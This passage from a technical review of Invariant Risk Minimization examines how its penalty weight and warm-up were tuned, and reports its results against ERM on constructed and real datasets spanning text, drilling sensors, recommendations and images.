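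Zhang and colleagues also made shape more reliable than colour, to check that the method did not depend on the stable feature being the second easiest to learn. IRMv1 with frozen Bonsai features reached 80.3%, compared with 71.7% for ERM. A competing method that always targets the second-easiest feature fell to 51.0%.

### Choosing λ and the warm-up without test data

Most of these results depend on settings that nobody could have chosen in a real application. The test environment represents unseen conditions, so training and tuning should not use its labels. The table lists how the settings were chosen in the experiments.

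| Experiment | Data used to choose settings |
|---|---|
| *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* | test accuracy, for when to stop |
| Zhang and colleagues, Colored MNIST | test accuracy, for λ, warm-up length and when to stop |
| Zhang and colleagues, tissue images | held-out images from the training hospitals, or a separate validation hospital |
| *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, selection test on Colored MNIST | held-out data from the training environments |

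For IRMv1 after an ERM warm-up, Zhang and colleagues used the test set to choose among 625 combinations of five penalty weights, five warm-up lengths and 25 stopping points. They acknowledge that this favours the ERM warm-up, because its results depend strongly on the number of epochs. The 68.9% is therefore what IRMv1 can achieve with the right settings, rather than what a practitioner should expect. The failures when starting from random weights are more convincing, because even choosing settings by test accuracy could not prevent them. The 2019 script trains for a fixed number of updates and reports the result after the last one, so it does not use the test set to decide when to stop. But its unrounded penalty weight suggests a random search, and the script does not show which data guided that search.

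The simplest alternative is to compare accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments, but this selects the wrong model. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts 85% of the training environments' labels and shape only 75%, so the comparison always favours models that use colour. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* tested this method on the dataset and found that it removed the penalty's entire benefit. The chosen IRMv1 models had 9.9% accuracy in the reversed environment, compared with 10.0% for ERM.

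Another option is to hold out an environment for validation. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* suggests this and notes that it requires at least four environments, with two for training, one for validation and one for testing. The validation environment must also differ enough from the others. In the two-coefficient model, the shape rule has a lower risk than the ERM solution only if colour agrees with the label less than about 70% of the time in the validation environment. If the comparison uses accuracy, the threshold is 75%. With training environments at 90% and 80%, validation on a third environment at 78% would still select the model that uses colour.

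The tissue images are real data, and the task is to detect tumours. Three hospitals supply images for training and a fourth for testing, with a fifth available for validation. Zhang and colleagues searched over λ from 0.5 to 1,000 and warm-ups from 0 to 10,000 updates. IRMv1 reached 68.6% test accuracy and ERM 66.6% when tuned on the training hospitals, compared with 68.5% and 70.2% when tuned on the fifth hospital. The standard deviations between runs were 6 to 10 points, so neither difference is meaningful. After an ERM warm-up, test accuracy also varied erratically with λ, which makes λ hard to tune.

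Frozen Bonsai features raised the accuracy of IRMv1 to 78.0% with the first kind of tuning and 79.1% with the second, and reduced the standard deviation to about 2 points. Accuracy also changed more smoothly with λ, and validation accuracy predicted test accuracy better. But ERM did about as well with these features, at 78.2% and 78.6%, so on this task the gain came from the better features and the IRMv1 penalty added almost nothing.

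One can also select models by the slopes that IRMv1 is supposed to control, which should be near zero on held-out data from the training environments as well as on the training data. With 5,000 held-out images per environment, the ERM solution's slopes of ±0.058 are six to nine standard errors from zero, so this check would detect it easily. The check would also detect memorization. A network with logits of ±10 has almost no slope on labels it has memorized, but its slope on new images is about 2 if it misclassifies 20% of them. Because a model that always outputs zero also passes, a sensible rule is to discard models whose held-out slopes clearly differ from zero and then choose the remaining model with the lowest risk.

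*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* tested a related rule, which scores models by a weighted combination of the risk and the penalties. The rule discards the early part of each run, picks the best-scoring step from the rest, and then compares the runs whose validation accuracy is high enough. On Colored MNIST, it raised IRMv1's accuracy in the reversed environment from 9.9% to 24.2%. Accuracy in the other two environments, each held out in turn, fell from 72.3% to 67.4% and from 72.6% to 64.8%. On two sets of ordinary photographs and drawings, accuracy in the worst environment rose by 0.8 and 1.4 points.

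An accuracy of 24.2% is far below the 50% expected from guessing. The selection rule uses minibatch losses recorded during training, and the paper warns that noise in these values can make the comparison unreliable. Slopes measured on a large held-out set would be more precise. Requiring high validation accuracy also favours models that use colour over the shape rule. No selection rule can help if none of the runs combined a suitable warm-up with a suitable λ.

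## Results on text, sensor, recommendation and image data

In a constructed test, the experimenter knows which feature is spurious and can check how much a model relies on it. Applications usually provide only an accuracy or an error on new data, which depends on the penalty, how the program estimates it, the schedule for λ and the choice of environments. That result can show whether the combination helps on a task, but not which part caused a failure, unless the experimenter changed one part at a time. Few of the studies below did this.

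### Shortcuts in text

The cleanest recent test is a text classification study by Grunenwald and colleagues. A frozen language model, DistilBERT, turns each text into 768 numbers, and training adjusts only a linear layer on top. The dummy multiplier stays at 1, as in IRMv1, and ERM trains the same weights. The layer is too small to memorize 70,000 or more texts, which removes one common cause of failure.

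The tasks were to predict whether readers found a book review helpful, which topic a news article covers, and whether a film description belongs to a thriller or a romance. Grunenwald and colleagues built shortcuts into each task by inserting words that depended on the label, inserting words that depended on a hidden cause of the label, or selecting examples so that a property such as length correlated with the label. Shortcuts based on the label or on selection matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. The test data reversed the correlation between the shortcut and the label.

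IRMv1 beat ERM by 7 to 58 percentage points on the reversed data in all nine combinations, but trailed it by 2 to 12 points on data like the training data. Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ = 100 after comparing accuracy on shifted data at 50, 75, 100 and 125, so the gains show how well IRMv1 can perform when such data are available for tuning.

The tuning runs also cast doubt on the results for one of the three kinds of shortcut, the hidden cause. For news articles with a hidden cause, the main comparison gives 24% accuracy for ERM and 70% for IRMv1. In the tuning runs, ERM reached 78% to 88% on this task, and IRMv1 at λ = 100 reached 76% to 83%. ERM beat IRMv1 at all four penalty weights on every hidden-cause task in these runs, although the paper states that IRM always won. The tuning figures are averages over several shortcut strengths, which may explain part of the conflict.

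Label noise mattered here as it did on Colored MNIST. With label-dependent words in the news articles and no flipped labels, ERM reached 81% and IRMv1 73%. With a quarter of the labels flipped, ERM fell to 31% while IRMv1 reached 81%.

In another experiment, Grunenwald and colleagues used the existing link between gender and profession in about 400,000 short biographies. Each task was to tell a mostly male profession from a mostly female one. They resampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession's majority 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and never in the test data. They used λ = 1,000, which they justify by the strength of the professional vocabulary rather than by a search. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43% with ERM to 79% with IRMv1. Accuracy improved for every pair, but for attorneys and paralegals it rose only from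 8% to 47%, which is still below chance.

The gain was larger for professions that DistilBERT represents similarly (28% to 72%) than for dissimilar ones (58% to 85%). This is partly because the experimenters flipped a quarter of the training labels without regard to gender, so gender could help a model only when the text left the profession in doubt. That happens more often when the professions are alike.

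### One penalty weight for two classes

The actor-name task shows the effect of λ most clearly. The model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In 5% of the training reviews, Grunenwald and colleagues replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman to signal a positive review or Adam Sandler to signal a negative one. The name matched the review's sentiment in all of the altered reviews in one environment and in 85% of them in the other.

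The *anti-correlated accuracy change* (ACAC) measures how much a model relies on the names. It is the drop in accuracy when the misleading name is inserted into the original test reviews, computed separately for negative and positive reviews and then averaged. A model whose predictions don't depend on the names scores zero. The accuracy in the table is calculated over the original reviews, reviews with a helpful name and reviews with a misleading name combined.

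| Training | Accuracy on shifted data | Drop, negative reviews | Drop, positive reviews | ACAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.739 | 0.221 | 0.151 | 0.186 |
| λ = 10 | 0.745 | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.146 |
| λ = 25 | 0.740 | 0.160 | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| λ = 50 | 0.732 | 0.134 | 0.031 | 0.082 |
| λ = 75 | 0.726 | 0.124 | −0.001 | 0.061 |
| λ = 100 | 0.704 | 0.148 | −0.051 | 0.049 |

Between λ = 10 and λ = 100, ACAC fell from 0.146 to 0.049 and accuracy from 0.745 to 0.704. But the last increase, from λ = 75 to λ = 100, did not reduce the model's reliance on the names. At λ = 100, inserting Sandler's name into positive reviews raises accuracy by 5 points, so both names now push the model towards "positive" and their effects partly cancel in the average. If we ignore the signs, the average change rises from 0.063 at λ = 75 to 0.100 at λ = 100.

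The same λ therefore removed the shortcut from positive reviews but left more than half of it in negative ones. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that the two names have associations of unequal strength in the frozen language model. The penalty uses one slope per environment, averaged over both classes, so it cannot treat the names separately. Giving each class its own multiplier would not help, because with two classes the resulting slopes are proportional to the single one.

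Pooled accuracy hides much of the benefit because ERM's gains from helpful names offset its losses from misleading ones. With misleading names, ERM was 57% accurate and IRMv1 at λ = 100 was 67% accurate. On the original reviews, IRMv1 scored 72% and ERM 76%, so the penalty also removed some useful information. The best λ depended on how common the shortcut was. When 25% of the training reviews contained an inserted name, λ = 50 raised accuracy from 71.7% to 72.8% and cut ACAC from 0.291 to 0.115.

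### Wells as environments

Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, applied the penalty to a regression problem in drilling. In a vibration called stick-slip, the drill bit repeatedly stops and then spins much faster than the motor at the surface. The model predicts the range of the bit's speed over 60 seconds, divided by its mean speed, from surface measurements such as torque. Each well is an environment, with six for training and three from other fields for testing.

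The formula Yahia and colleagues use matches IRMv1. Its penalty is the squared derivative of each well's squared error with respect to a number β that multiplies the output, evaluated at β = 1.0. They call β "trainable", which would contradict the formula if the optimizer changed β, but they may mean only that the software tracks β to differentiate with respect to it. They tried penalty weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 1,000, and kept 1 because it gave the lowest prediction loss.

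The error measure is dynamic time warping, which compares the predicted and true curves after stretching or compressing them in time so that they line up. The baseline is an ordinary network without a penalty. The adversarial method trains features that a second network cannot use to identify the well the data came from.

| Test well | Baseline | IRMv1 | Adversarial | Baseline, fine-tuned on the test well |
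|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.120 | 0.122 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.075 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.100 |

IRMv1 reduced the error by about 8% on average over five runs, but the penalty may not be the cause. The IRMv1 network also has several fully connected layers that the baseline lacks. Separating the effects of the two changes would require a run of the same network with a penalty weight of zero.

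The penalty weight of 1 is also very small. If a model's outputs in one well are all slightly too large or too small, the IRMv1 penalty is about 4m times the resulting increase in squared error, where m is the mean square of the outputs. For outputs around 0.5, 4m is about 1, so the penalty only doubles what such an error adds to the training loss. When some labels from the new well are available, ordinary fine-tuning is a strong alternative. In the last column of the table, the baseline had also been trained on the first 10% of the test well's labelled data, and it did at least as well as IRMv1 on all three wells.

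### Views and purchases as environments

In *RMBRec*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) predict purchases from what users of online shops view, save, put in a cart and buy, treating each kind of behaviour as an environment. Their main method penalizes the variance of the risks across these environments, as V-REx does, but they also tested two gradient penalties.

The names of these two penalties are misleading. The one called "IRM-V2" fixes the multiplier at 1, which makes it IRMv1 as the rest of the literature defines it. The one called "IRM-V1" also trains the classifier w, but its formula still takes the gradient at w = 1. Once w moves away from 1, that penalty no longer measures the gradient at the classifier in use.

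The table gives the hit rate, which is the share of users whose held-out test purchase appeared in the top ten recommendations. The models differ only in the invariance penalty.

| Penalty | Taobao | TMall | Beibei |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 13.21% | 13.60% | 8.71% |
| IRMv1 (multiplier fixed) | 13.89% | 13.04% | 9.02% |
| classifier trained | 14.56% | 14.11% | 9.13% |
| variance of the risks | 14.62% | 15.49% | 9.24% |

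IRMv1 improved results on two datasets and worsened them on TMall, although Cai and colleagues write that every variant beat the model without a penalty. They tested each gradient penalty at only one setting, without sweeping λ, so tuning could change the ranking.

The environments may also have caused the poor result on TMall. That dataset has 1.8 million views but only 1,996 additions to a cart, and IRMv1 gives the noisy slope of the smallest environment the same weight as the others. Leaving out the cart data raised the main method's hit rate from 15.49% to 18.95%. A more basic problem is that viewing and buying are different outcomes, rather than the same target recorded under different conditions, so the best scale for a model's scores may legitimately differ between them.

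### Comparison with well-tuned ERM

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), two of IRM's inventors, built DomainBed and found that IRMv1 and similar methods often fail to beat carefully tuned ERM. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) tested IRM on natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Grunenwald and colleagues recount that IRM brought little benefit in these tests when the environments were natural genres of text, and did better when the experimenters built environments that differed in a known bias.

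Yoshida and Slavakis trace the problem to training environments that are too similar. Their bound on the squared slope implies that a model with low training risk has a small penalty whatever features it uses. If a spurious feature predicts well in every training environment, the penalty may be close to zero in those environments and large in a new one. In the extreme case, a network memorizes its training data, so its training risk and penalty are both close to zero.

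Their remedy is to imitate environments more extreme than the observed ones. Let J^e be their per-example penalty in environment e, and let n be the number of environments. They propose two replacements for the IRMv1 penalty:

$$C_{\text{mm}} = (1 - n\alpha)\,\max_e J^e + \alpha \sum_e J^e, \qquad C_{\text{v}} = \sum_e J^e + \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}_e(J^e)$$

The number α is the smallest weight an environment can receive, and it can be negative. With two environments and α = −1, the first penalty is twice the larger J minus the smaller one. The second adds a term, weighted by γ, that penalizes differences between the environments.

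In a simulated regression with five stable and five spurious inputs, the max-based penalty cut IRMv1's average squared error on the stable weights from 0.49 to 0.22 when the environments differed widely. With the most similar pair of environments, the error fell from 1.42 to 1.01. That is no better than setting every weight to zero, which would give an error of 1 because the true weights are all 1. Like the per-example penalty, the max-based penalty is also sensitive to noise in the target. In the running example, at α = −1, it is 2,800 for the correct X1 rule and about 220 for the ERM rule.

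Yoshida and Slavakis then trained a large image network, ResNet-18, on four datasets. Two have artificial colours. The other two are PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS, which contains photographs from four sources. The researchers tested on paintings for PACS and on one unseen source for VLCS.

| Method | Coloured digits | Coloured clothing | PACS | VLCS |
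|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 28.4% | 76.7% | 57.7% |
| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| variance-based remedy | 68.1% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 58.4% |
| max-based remedy | 66.8% | 73.5% | 72.7% | 59.0% |

IRMv1 performs far better than ERM on the coloured images and about as well on the others, but the penalty weight and model selection also differed. Following earlier work, Yoshida and Slavakis set λ to one million for the coloured images, as in the batch-size study, and to 1 for PACS and VLCS. They selected models using data from the test environment for the coloured images and from the training environments for PACS and VLCS. If the slopes on PACS and VLCS are as small as on Colored MNIST, where a weight of 1 hardly matters, IRMv1 was almost the same method as ERM on those two datasets, and the near-tie is little evidence of what a strong penalty would do.

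In *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) compared the methods on further image tasks, using code based on DomainBed and a random search over 20 settings. Their ERM runs drew training images at random, whereas IRM and several other methods drew equally from each environment. On Waterbirds, where the background is a shortcut for the type of bird, accuracy was 63% for ERM and 89% for IRM. Three other methods with the same balanced sampling reached 90% to 91%, so the sampling, rather than the IRM penalty, may explain much of the gain.

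On Spawrious, a set of computer-generated dog pictures with misleading backgrounds, IRM scored 93% against ERM's 91% on an easy version, but 65% against 77% on a hard one. The same three methods reached about 77% with balanced sampling, so the sampling does not explain IRM's low score on the hard version. The cause could still be the penalty, its minibatch estimate or its schedule.

### Environments with different label frequencies

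Label frequencies often differ between real data sources, and IRM can then reject a stable feature. Suppose that at each of two hospitals, a phrase appears in 80% of the clinical notes that mention drug abuse and in 20% of the others. If half of the first hospital's notes mention drug abuse, 80% of its notes with the phrase do too. If only a tenth of the second hospital's notes mention drug abuse, the figure there is 31%. No single classifier that uses the phrase is optimal at both hospitals, so relying on it violates the invariance constraint. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the classes balanced, and they warn that their results do not extend to cases where the class frequencies change.

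Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, study this kind of data, including clinical notes from several sources. They aim for a different condition, which is that the model's predictions should not depend on the source among examples with the same label. The phrase in the example meets that condition. Their toolkit includes IRM among nineteen methods, and they conclude that removing the correlation between source and label from the training data remains a strong baseline. Resampling can remove this correlation, and it needs the same record of sources as IRM but no penalty weight or warm-up.
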